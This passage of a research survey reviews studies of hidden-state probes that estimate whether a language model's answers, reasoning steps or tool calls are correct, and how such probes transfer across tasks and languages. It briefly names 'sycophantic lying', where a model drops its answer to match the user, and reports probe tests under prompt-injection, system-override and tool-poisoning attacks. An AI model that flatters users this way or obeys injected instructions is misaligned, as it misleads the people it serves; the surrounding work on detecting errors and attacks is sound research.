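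Obeso and colleagues also tried using the detector to stop an answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the 70B model normally attempted 76.1% of questions and got 27.9% of those right. With the detector, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, but right answers also fell, from about 21 to 10. The researchers consider this loss of correct answers too large for practical use.

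### When the labels go out of date

Training can also change the model's answers, which can make the correctness labels outdated. Suppose the model used to answer that Hungerford is in Ireland, and the training data labels this as wrong. If the updated model answers "England", the old label no longer applies. Kapoor and colleagues expect these changing labels to make it hard to build uncertainty estimation into a model's main training. A strong KL penalty limits the problem by keeping the answers nearly the same, but it can't help when the training is meant to teach the model new facts.

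Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested a severe version of this by training LoRA adapters on early checkpoints (saved versions) of models still in pre-training and applying them to later checkpoints that had learned much more. Besides AUROC, they looked at questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong, where a good estimator should give the right answer more confidence. The table shows how often this happened for Olmo 3 32B on TriviaQA, counting ties as half and weighting facts gained and facts lost equally.

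| Confidence estimate | AUROC, all questions | Right answer scored higher, changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Early adapter on the later model | 0.860 | 64% |
| Early adapter on the early model, judging the later model's answers | 0.858 | 65% |
| Early model's confidence in its own answers, reused | 0.832 | 50% |
| Adapter trained on the later model | 0.898 | 69% |

The third row uses neither the later model nor its answers, yet its AUROC is 0.832 because mostly the same questions are easy for both checkpoints. A high overall AUROC is therefore weak evidence that an old estimator reflects what the model has since learned. Moving the early adapter to the later model didn't help here either, since the early model predicted equally well whether the new answers were correct, but it helped slightly for Olmo 3 7B.

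Adapters trained early in pre-training still worked well on the finished model, as measured by AUROC. In Olmo 3 7B, an adapter trained a tenth of the way through pre-training scored 0.870 on the finished model, compared with 0.885 for one trained on the finished model itself. The adapter trained on the finished model scored only 0.671 on the early model. Wang and colleagues suggest that features present early in training tend to persist, while an adapter trained late can depend on features that the early model lacks.

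Training one adapter on several checkpoints at once generally helped. The gain was largest for Marin 8B, where the AUROC on later checkpoints rose from 0.783 to 0.834 for all questions and from 0.642 to 0.806 for the changed ones. Part of the 0.806 comes from an easy cue, which is that later checkpoints are right more often. A baseline that used only the checkpoint's age scored 0.783 on the changed questions.

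## Judging correctness during step-by-step reasoning

A model that reasons at length may write several answers before its final one, and one wrong step can make an otherwise correct solution fail. In an example from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5 3B had to work out how much milk 52 cows give in a week at 5 liters a day each. It correctly found 260 liters a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and answered 7,800.

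An estimator could predict from the first few lines of a solution that the final answer will be wrong, check the final answer once the model has written it, or find the step where the solution failed. Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at the others. For example, a probe that detects hard problems can predict many wrong answers without identifying which step went wrong.

### Checking answers along the way

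Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to distinguish right intermediate answers from wrong ones. For example, a longer solution to the milk problem might first reach 7,800, then correct this to 1,820, and finally get 1,820 again by another method. The first intermediate answer would be wrong and the other two right.

1. Split the reasoning into paragraphs, and start a new chunk at each paragraph with a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check".
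2. Have Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the answer in each chunk, if there is one, and compare it with the reference.
3. Merge each chunk that has no answer into the nearest one that does.
4. Store the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each chunk.
5. Train a small neural network to predict from this state whether the chunk's answer is right.

The researchers tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and trained their networks on at most 1,000 problems per dataset. The best network often had no hidden layer, making it a linear probe. For the 8B model based on Llama, AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across all models and datasets. It was usually highest on AIME, which had only 30 test problems.

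Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for final answers in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. Just before Qwen3 8B wrote its answer to a competition problem, a probe trained on MATH predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for token probabilities.

Both results show that probes can help decide which answers to trust. But neither paper compares right and wrong answers to the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems may account for part of the scores.

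### Stopping when the probe is confident

Zhang and colleagues used their probe to stop the model's reasoning at the first intermediate answer that scored above a threshold. If the three answers in the milk example scored 0.20, 0.90 and 0.95, a threshold of 0.85 would stop the model at the second answer and skip the extra check.

On MATH, the 8B Llama-based model was right 88.6% of the time when it reasoned to the end. Stopping early at a threshold of 0.85 used about 24% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, or about two fewer correct answers in 500 problems. A threshold of 0.90 used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. These thresholds come from a comparison on the test problems, so one chosen in advance might do slightly worse. A live system would also have to detect intermediate answers as they appear, which Gemini did here.

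Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, while using the probe to decide when to stop gave 87.4% for a similar number of tokens. Part of this advantage could come from differences in problem difficulty, since a rule that stopped early only on easy problems might also beat stopping after a fixed number.

### When the answer is settled before the reasoning

Early stopping would save even more if the model's answer were already fixed before it started reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to forecast events from news articles. They added an empty reasoning block after the prompt, which forced the model to answer without reasoning.

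On 67% of 302 test questions, the model's immediate answer matched the answer it gave most often after reasoning. The figures for two other question sets were 64% and 56%. Reasoning improved accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

For the 8B version of the model, correctness probes already had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, and the researchers' chosen probe, applied late in the reasoning, scored 0.756. The model's stated confidence ranked forecasts equally well, at 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for stated confidence.

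Sarfati and colleagues then trained a classifier to decide when the 32B model could skip its reasoning. Using it saved 30% to 47% of the generated tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. The classifier used the probabilities of the possible immediate answers, so it didn't require hidden states.

These results support predicting whether a forecast will be correct before the reasoning starts, but they may not carry over to mathematics. The forecasts depended heavily on the articles in the prompt. The 8B model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles mentioned the answer, and on 26% to 33% when they didn't. A mathematics problem requires calculation, and in Zhang and colleagues' test, stopping after a fixed number of answers lowered the score by about six points.

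Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether each intermediate answer on MATH would be correct before the model wrote it. Their predictions were 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. About 77% of the answers were correct, so labeling every answer correct would have been more accurate than the early predictions. AUROC also rose as the answer approached. But even the early predictions could use information from answers the model had written in previous chunks.

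### Early signs in a looped model

Kirin dealt with this problem by excluding solutions that had already stated an answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is looped, meaning that each token passes through the same 48 layers four times. At first Kirin cut each solution just before its final-answer line, but in one set of logic puzzles 56% of the solutions had stated the correct conclusion before that point. The later tests used only the first 48 tokens of solutions that had not yet given an answer.

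On the second set of puzzles, the hidden states gave only a small, uncertain gain over token confidence and facts about the question, but a probe on them still ranked the correct solution above the wrong one in 74% of 73 same-question pairs. Part of the information they add beyond question difficulty seems to be how soon the model will answer. Across all 237 same-question pairs, the correct solution reached its final answer later than the wrong one 78% of the time. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs correctly when the wrong solution reached its answer first, but only 52% of the others.

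The visible text was about as informative as the hidden states. On the 73 pairs, a classifier based on the words in the prompt and the first 48 tokens ranked 75% correctly, and a fine-tuned language model, DeBERTa, ranked 72% correctly. Kirin's results therefore support early prediction on these puzzles, but not the claim that it requires access to the model. The probe ranked 53% of the pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on another version of the model, and both intervals include chance.

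The signal is also less useful once several solutions are complete. Kirin built a baseline from the length and confidence of four finished answers, how much they agreed, and facts about the question. Adding the early probe to this baseline didn't measurably improve decisions about which answers to withhold.

### Wrong answers with high stated confidence

In the milk example, Qwen2.5 3B rated its confidence in the wrong answer at 5 out of 5, while Yuan and colleagues' probe gave it a 93% chance of being wrong. The probe was a logistic regression on the last token of each solution, trained on 100 MATH problems and tested on 200 others. The table gives AUROCs for detecting the 3B model's wrong solutions.

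| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.823 |
| P(True) | 0.721 |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 |

The model's confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. The probe's score was unusually high on this model, compared with a range of 0.724 to 0.852 on the four other models with held-out results.

Some solutions counted as errors may have been unfinished. Yuan and colleagues limited the reasoning to 512 tokens, and their 72B model solved only 33% of the training problems, compared with 53% for the 3B model. If many of the 72B model's solutions reached the limit, the probe could have scored well by detecting that the text had been cut off, but the paper doesn't report how many did. Kirin found that such limits can badly distort labels. In that work, 60.6% of the looped model's GSM8K answers counted as correct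 with a limit of 224 tokens, while 94.2% of its readable answers did with a limit of 448.

Yuan and colleagues also looked for signs of failure in the first step. On a smaller test of 89 problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.787 after the first step and 0.800 at the end, both well below the 0.953 in the main test. The researchers don't explain the difference. A classifier based on the words of the first step scored only 0.590, and they take this as evidence that the error isn't apparent from the text. But that classifier was weak. On Kirin's first set of puzzles, a similar one scored 0.641, while DeBERTa, a stronger text classifier, scored 0.770, slightly above the probe's 0.758.

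The mathematics probe was of little use on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, scoring 0.54 for the 3B model and 0.55 for the 7B model. Yuan and colleagues report 0.63 to 0.69 for probes trained on ARC, but this range mixes cross-validation with held-out results. On held-out questions, the ARC-trained probes scored 0.54 for the 3B model and 0.69 for the 7B model, so the change of task clearly lowered the score only for the 7B model.

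Sarfati and colleagues tested whether written reasoning leaves out things that affect the forecast by removing one news article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases, this moved the 8B model's stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning text changed no more than it would have between repeated runs. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases. The probe therefore responded to changes in the forecast that appeared in the stated probability but not in the reasoning text.

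### Does the signal cause the errors?

A direction in the hidden states can predict errors without causing them. Yuan and colleagues tested for a causal role by changing the hidden states while the model wrote:

h′ = h − α(h·u)u

Here u is the probe's error direction, scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 1) and u is (1, 0), setting α = 1 removes the error component and gives (0, 1), while α = 2 reverses it and gives (−3, 1). Changing h this way raised accuracy only slightly, from 53% to at most 56% for the 3B model and from 60% to at most 64% for the 7B model. At α = 8, the 3B model's accuracy fell to 47%.

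The researchers also tried activation patching, which copies hidden states from a correct solution into another attempt at the same problem. The 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and to zero when they used an equal mix of original and copied states. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A hidden state contains much more than an error signal, including what the model needs to continue its current sentence, so replacing all of it can ruin a solution whether or not the error direction has any effect. When the researchers removed only the error direction in the same test, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. The reported percentages fit a test of about 15 problems, so the gain may be only two problems, but it isn't evidence against a causal role.

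Their other two tests were about whether the signal is useful. In one, the probe chose among 12 solutions to each problem:

| Choice of solution | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 72% |
| Probe | 62% | 70% |
| Most common answer | 75% | 75% |
| Best possible choice | 88% | 91% |

The poor selection results suggest that much of the high AUROC came from differences between problems. Error scores still differed somewhat between right and wrong solutions to the same problem. On 18 problems with both kinds of solution, the 3B model's wrong solutions had an average error score of 0.48, and its right ones 0.28. The difference was much smaller for the 14B model.

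In the other test, asking the model to review all its solutions lowered accuracy by three points. Accuracy rose by just one point when the model reviewed only the solutions known to be wrong, so it often couldn't fix an error even when detection was perfect.

Other attempts to act on the signal also failed. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction to add to the looped model's hidden states, and none consistently improved its answers. The tests were small, and Kirin doesn't claim that no method can work. *What Am I Missing?* used a probe to decide when a model should pause and ask a question, usually answered by another copy of the same model. The answers to these questions made correct solutions wrong as often as they fixed wrong ones.

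### Finding the step that failed

Correcting an error partway through a solution requires knowing where to restart. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether probes can find that point. They used Qwen3 4B and 8B on hard mathematics problems and divided each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. From many of these steps, they had the model generate several continuations, called rollouts, and recorded how often these reached the right answer.

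The failing step is the first one after which the success rate stays at or below 0.1. Suppose we run eight rollouts from each of steps 0 to 5, and the numbers that succeed are 4, 2, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The failing step is step 4. It isn't step 2, because one rollout from step 3 succeeded, a rate of 0.125.

For the 4B model, about 39% of wrong solutions had a failing step by this definition. Another 56% had little chance of being correct even before the first step, so the problem was probably too hard for the model. The remaining 5% could still have reached a correct answer from the last point tested.

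A probe trained on final answers predicted whether a solution was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using simple features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead was smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had required in advance.

With a cut-off of 0.5, this probe missed 81% of the 8B model's solutions with a failing step and 47% of the solutions that could still have been rescued at the end. The cut-off explains part of this, because about 83% of all solutions were right and a calibrated probe will rarely give one less than a 50% chance of being right. Another probe, trained partly on rollouts from the same hidden states, ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order, so a low score doesn't reliably identify which kind occurred.

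To judge how well probes locate the failing step, Subhnil and colleagues compared them with a rule that uses only the number of steps, L:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

One baseline for locating the step where a solution fails is to pick the step a fixed fraction f of the way through, using the f that worked best on other problems. With f = 0.75, it picks step 15 of a 21-step solution. This baseline is strong because failing steps tend to come late. A prediction counts as correct if it falls within two steps of the failing one.

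The value probe was trained to predict the success rate of rollouts. The final-label probe was trained only on final answers, and it selected the step where its score dropped most. The pointer probe was trained directly on labelled failing steps. The table gives hit rates for the 4B model.

| Probe | Test solutions | Probe hits | Length rule hits | Runs won by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value and final-label probes, all solutions | 818 | 32–38% | 45% | 0 of 20 |
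| Value probe, unseen problems | 205–242 | 34–36% | 48% | 0 of 10 |
| Final-label probe, same problems | 205–242 | 30–34% | 48% | 0 of 10 |
| Pointer probe, unseen problems | 2,289 | 45–46% | 47% | 0 of 10 |

The 20 runs in the first row come from two probes, two sets of input features and five random seeds. About two thirds of the test solutions in each run had also been in the value probe's training data. This overlap should have helped the value probe, so it can't explain why the probe did worse than the length rule. The result is the same in the second row, where the overlap was removed. The final-label probe's training data is unknown, so some overlap may remain in the third row.

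The pointer probe performed about as well as the rule, with a difference within the margin of error. Averaging five pointer probes beat the rule by 2.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0) in one training set-up and by 1.7 points in the other, though the second gain is uncertain. The hidden states may therefore contain some information about the failing step beyond the solution's length, but no single probe extracted enough of it to beat the rule.

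The test also had an indexing error, so for about half of the solutions, the state stored for the final step came from an earlier one. The labels are noisy too, because they are based on 4 to 16 rollouts at each tested step. Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels matter more than the indexing error.

ReProbe's better results on reasoning steps don't contradict this, because it predicts whether each step is valid. A model can make an invalid step and later correct it, or make a valid step that doesn't lead to the answer.

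Rollouts can locate the failing step directly, but they take much more computation. A search using stored rollouts came within two steps of it in 80.4% of cases after checking an average of 6.6 points per solution. Each point needs at least four rollouts, so the search requires at least 26 extra continuations per solution on average. The search used the same rollouts that defined the correct labels, so its accuracy with fresh rollouts would probably be lower.

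## How well trained estimators transfer to new tasks, domains and languages

A probe trained on trivia may later be used on new topics or answer formats, tasks that need another skill, text in another language, or the actions of a model under attack. New topics and formats often reduce performance only slightly. SAPLMA did well on statements about unseen topics, and Kapoor and colleagues' LoRA estimators did only slightly worse when moved between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. A new skill can reduce performance much more, as when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia-trained direction stayed near chance on GSM8K.

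### Ten datasets tested against each other

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. For each test dataset, they used the layer and token that suited it best, which gave the transferred probes some help that they wouldn't get in deployment. The score was

transfer score = max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

The transfer score is the larger of a probe's AUROC and one minus that AUROC, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.30, which ranks most pairs of answers backwards, scores 0.70. The score was meant to count signals that carry over to a new dataset but in reverse. Because it can't fall below 0.5, noise can only raise the score of a useless probe. Two useless probes with AUROCs of 0.46 and 0.54 average 0.50, but both get a transfer score of 0.54. A reversed signal is also harmful in practice unless someone has labels from the new task that reveal the reversal.

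For Mistral 7B Instruct, most of the scores were above 0.5, but Orgad and colleagues found that for most pairs of datasets the probes did little or no better than their best token-based baseline. That baseline, the lowest token score within the exact answer, requires no training. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of a general truth signal than they first seemed. The probes did beat the baseline when transferred between some tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and film roles) or common-sense reasoning (the pronoun tests and logical inference). Transfer between TriviaQA and arithmetic worked better in one direction than the other, which the researchers couldn't explain.

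They conclude that models have many skill-specific signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one. Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's shows that a transferred probe is rarely worth using instead of the baseline. It doesn't show that the probe had learned the same signal as the baseline, because two detectors with an AUROC of 0.70 can make different mistakes. Measuring the gain from combining the probe with the baseline would test this.

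### One truth direction or several

Orgad and colleagues disputed the idea that one direction in the hidden states marks truth in every domain, which they attribute to Marks and Tegmark (2023) among others. The earlier evidence for this idea was less clear than the attribution suggests. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) lists Marks and Tegmark's work among papers with generally poor transfer.

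Azizian and colleagues' own experiments support the skill-specific view. They trained a separate logistic regression probe on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to each of seven datasets. The probes for three sets of factual questions transferred to one another, while those for biology and mathematics mostly failed on other datasets. They also measured the cosine similarity between the probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. The similarity was above 0.7 between the probes for TriviaQA and NQ, a set of Google queries, but below 0.5 for most pairs.

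They loosely call the directions in most pairs nearly orthogonal. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within 0.04 of zero. Less similar probes transferred worse, but similarity explained only 35% of the variation in transfer.

The ordinary cosine between two probes' weights can also be misleading because hidden states vary much more in some dimensions than in others. Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but the correlation between their scores is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1), or about 0.98, because both scores depend almost entirely on the first number.

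Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a measure that allows for this:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how the numbers in the hidden states vary together. The measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between the datasets tested, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it looks, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores. If the probe trained on the target dataset is nearly perfect, any probe that closely agrees with it must also do well. Training that probe requires labels from the target dataset, so the measure can't predict transfer to a task without labels.

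The datasets contained true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on "sycophantic lying", where the model drops its original answer to match what the user believes. Another probe, trained on statements that followed an instruction to play a dishonest person, had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds.

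Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains, and it did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists. But they tested the probe on the domains it was trained on, so the result doesn't show that anyone could find the direction without examples of the hard cases. After they removed four general directions from the hidden states, new probes could still detect truth within the domain they were trained on, but their accuracy on other domains fell towards chance. A model can therefore hold both broad and narrow truth signals, and a probe trained on one dataset may use both.

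The choice of layer also affects how general a probe appears. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on them from layer 4. But on negated versions, probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs close to zero, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. Azizian and colleagues tested only the last layer and the one three-quarters of the way through the model, so they may have missed some transfer in the middle layers.

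For correctness estimation, the results of Orgad et al. and Azizian et al. should count for more than those of Ying et al., because both studies used answers that the models wrote. Most of Ying et al.'s evidence for a general direction comes from prewritten statements, which are often easier to classify.

### From simple sums to word problems

A probe can transfer to a more complex task if that task includes the same computation. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B's hidden state at the equals sign in three-digit sums. The probes predicted whether the first digit of the model's answer would be right.

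One design decodes both the digit the model is about to write and the correct digit from the same hidden state, and predicts an error if they differ. To decode a digit, it projects the state onto a plane and measures the angle of the resulting point. Each digit takes up 36 degrees, so an angle of 252 degrees means 7. Most of the designs Sun and colleagues tried were over 90% accurate in the later layers, on data where half the answers were right.

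The same probes reached about 85% accuracy on GSM8K problems that need only addition, with the model writing each step as an equation in a fixed format. This was nearly the same as the accuracy of probes trained on these steps. The surrounding text was new, but the operation and the probed token stayed the same, so this is a much smaller change than the change from trivia to word problems.

The transferred detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. When prompted to redo the flagged steps, the model fixed at most 11.8% of the wrong ones, and most versions of the prompt left all 22 correct ones unchanged.

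### From French to other languages

*Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) trained a linear probe on a model's answers to French questions and tested it on five other languages. The probe's input is a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers at the last token of the answer. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of Google queries that people translated into many languages.

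| Language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, French-trained probe | AUROC, probe trained on that language | ECE, French-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.16 |

The French-trained probe's ranking transferred almost perfectly to Spanish and Russian and worst to Japanese. Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens with linguistic distance from French, although Russian did better here than English. On a second dataset, an open-ended version of MMLU, the probe scored between 0.72 and 0.75 in all five languages.

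A token-probability baseline was hard to beat, as in Orgad and colleagues' matrix. On MKQA, the probability of the answer, adjusted for length, had AUROCs of 0.81 in Spanish, 0.79 in Russian and 0.81 in Japanese. The probe was far better calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 in these languages, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for the baseline. But good calibration was easy to achieve on this dataset, since giving every answer the same probability of 0.18, the model's accuracy in French, would have produced an error of at most 0.08 in any of the six languages.

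### When the share of correct answers changes

Kyriakou and colleagues attribute much of the loss of calibration to differences in the model's accuracy between languages. Suppose a probe learned from a task on which 80% of the answers were correct, and only 50% are correct on a new task. If right answers and wrong answers each look the same to the probe as before, the proper correction is

new odds = old odds × (new odds of a correct answer / old odds of a correct answer)

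The odds of a correct answer fell from 0.8/0.2 = 4 to 1, so we have to divide every estimate's odds by 4. An estimate of 0.80 (odds of 4) should fall to 0.50 (odds of 1), and an estimate of 0.90 should fall to 0.69. The order of the answers stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change.

This can't explain all of the results. The model was equally accurate in French and Spanish on MKQA, but the calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.20. On the second dataset, accuracy fell only from 27% in French to 22% in Russian, while the error rose from 0.16 to 0.42. The change of language must also have shifted the probe's scores.

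### Tool calls

Models that act as agents use tools by writing structured calls, for example to request a weather forecast. A call may have the right form but the wrong value, such as the wrong city. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the last token of each call to detect such errors.

Probes trained and tested on Glaive, a dataset of about 35,000 function calls, had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98 on five 8B models. Transfer was tested between Glaive and a smaller benchmark, BFCL. For probes trained to detect wrong values on one dataset and tested on the other, AUROC peaked at about 0.70 to 0.75. The best layers were 50% to 60% of the way through the model, where AUROC was about 0.10 higher than in the earliest layers.

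The drop can't come from a change of skill or type of error, because both datasets involve tool calls with wrong values. The probes may have learned features specific to one dataset, such as its tools or the wording of its requests. Probes trained on BFCL may also have had too few errors to learn from, since its 750 examples per model include only about 40 to 55 wrong values at the error rates Yeats and colleagues report. But transfer from Glaive, which has many more examples, was also limited.

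Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on some types of error in BFCL and tested them on others. In one test, the probes were trained on wrong values, missing parameters and syntax errors, then tested on errors that included unnecessary calls and invented tool names. AUROC was above 0.75 for many models, and about 0.05 to 0.10 higher for 70B models than for those with around 8B parameters. Probes therefore seem able to detect a new kind of error, at least when the requests come from the same benchmark.

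### Agents under attack

In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on an agent's ordinary tool use and tested them under three kinds of attack. One was prompt injection, which hides malicious instructions in data the agent reads. The labels recorded whether each action was correct, not whether an attack was present. Each cell in the table gives the probe's AUROC, followed by the AUROC of average token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about the tokens in its call.

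| Condition | GLM-4.6V-Flash 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.699 / 0.718 | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.695 / 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.676 / 0.723 | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.702 / 0.763 |
| System override | 0.621 / 0.711 | 0.575 / 0.782 | 0.431 / 0.758 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.711 / 0.733 | 0.642 / 0.799 | 0.731 / 0.759 |

The probe scored lower than entropy in every setting, including those without an attack, so a failure to transfer explains only part of its poor results. Prompt injection and tool poisoning hardly changed its scores. System override lowered them for all three models, and to below chance for Qwen2.5 14B. After correction for 72 comparisons, only six differences between the probe and the simple uncertainty scores were statistically significant, all for Qwen2.5 14B under system override.

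The experiment is a weak test of how well probes can perform under attack. Bhandari and Lingthep used the last layer at the last token before the call, so the probe's score couldn't reflect what the model then wrote, while entropy could. They also had only 1,027 training records across the three models and fitted separate probes for different steps of a task. A probe on a middle layer at the end of the call might have done better in all four conditions.

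### Training on several datasets

Training on a mix of datasets should make it harder for a probe to rely on the quirks of any one of them, but the two most direct tests gave conflicting results on whether this is enough for good transfer. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of their seven datasets and tested it on the seventh, where it did substantially worse than a probe trained on that dataset. A more complex estimator, with 16 small networks and a rule for choosing between them, did no better. Even when they used labels from the target dataset to find the best combination of the probe directions from the other six, the result was worse than the probe trained on the target.

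By contrast, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found large gains from training probes on three datasets other than the one used for testing, rather than on TruthfulQA alone. The table gives AUROCs averaged over science questions, common-sense questions and claims to verify.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
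| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The average leaves out HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark with a different structure. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Under Orgad and colleagues' transfer score, the 0.18 would become 0.82.

The type of data may explain much of the disagreement. Cho and colleagues gave the models ready-made right and wrong answers, whereas Azizian and colleagues used the models' own answers, on datasets that covered a wider range of skills, including mathematics. Kadavath and colleagues also used models' own answers but did find a benefit from mixed training, as their head trained on four tasks did better on GSM8K than the one trained only on trivia. Mixed training therefore seems worth trying, but it doesn't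 guarantee good results on a task that differs from everything in the mixture.

### Changing the prompt or the labels

In *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) put each statement inside a question about whether it was true and probed the hidden state at the end of that prompt. They did this to keep the probe from learning the statement's subject instead of its truth.

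In Llama 2 7B Chat, a simple version of the prompt raised the cosine similarity between the truth directions for cities and inventions from 0.25 to 0.85. The prompt chosen for the main tests raised SAPLMA's average accuracy on new topics from 66% to 77%. Accuracy rose from 49% to 73% in transfer from affirmative to negated statements, but only from 50% to 53% in transfer to statements joined by "or".

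The researchers chose this prompt using labels from all six topics, including those used for testing. That probably made little difference, because all ten candidate prompts helped a simpler difference-of-means probe. The benefit was smaller on the model's own answers to TruthfulQA, where the prompt raised SAPLMA's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the grading cut-off. Using the prompt also requires an extra pass through the model for each answer.

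In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) also changed the labels. They added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a neural network to predict whether the added word was right. A correct answer followed by "True" and a wrong one followed by "False" both get the label 1. With equal numbers of all four combinations, features of the answer such as its length can't predict the label on their own.

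One method was trained on TriviaQA answers from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and tested on HaluEval and PopQA. It beat an ordinary correctness probe in five of six tests, with an average AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.62. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary probe was better for two of the three models.

However, the new labels don't rule out shortcuts. If short answers tend to be correct, a neural network can learn to detect short answers followed by "True" and long ones followed by "False". The gain could also come from probing a different token, since the added word may prompt the model to evaluate the answer. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the token and the labels together. In Kossen and colleagues' tests, probes trained to predict semantic entropy transferred better than probes trained on correctness labels.

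### Using a few answers from the new task

If a probe still ranks answers well on a new task but its probabilities are wrong, a small graded sample from that task could correct them. Fifty graded answers are enough to estimate the share of correct answers to within about 14 percentage points, and that estimate can then go into the odds formula. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest recalibration for new languages but don't test it. They mention temperature scaling as one method, but it isn't suited to a change in the share of correct answers because it can't move an estimate from one side of 0.5 to the other.

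Recalibration can't help if the estimator's scores don't separate correct from incorrect answers on the new task. The graded sample would at least reveal this, or show that the ranking is reversed, as it was on HaluEval.

An application that has no graded answers from the new task can use a stricter threshold for accepting answers. Azizian and colleagues tested conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from the probe's scores on other tasks, to try to accept at most 30% of wrong answers.

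| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 56% |
| Version for multiple tasks | 9% | 24% |

These are averages over the new tasks. With the standard version, at least 47% of wrong answers got through in the worst fifth of cases, because its guarantee assumes that the new data resemble the old. The version for multiple tasks was much safer but rejected three-quarters of the right answers.

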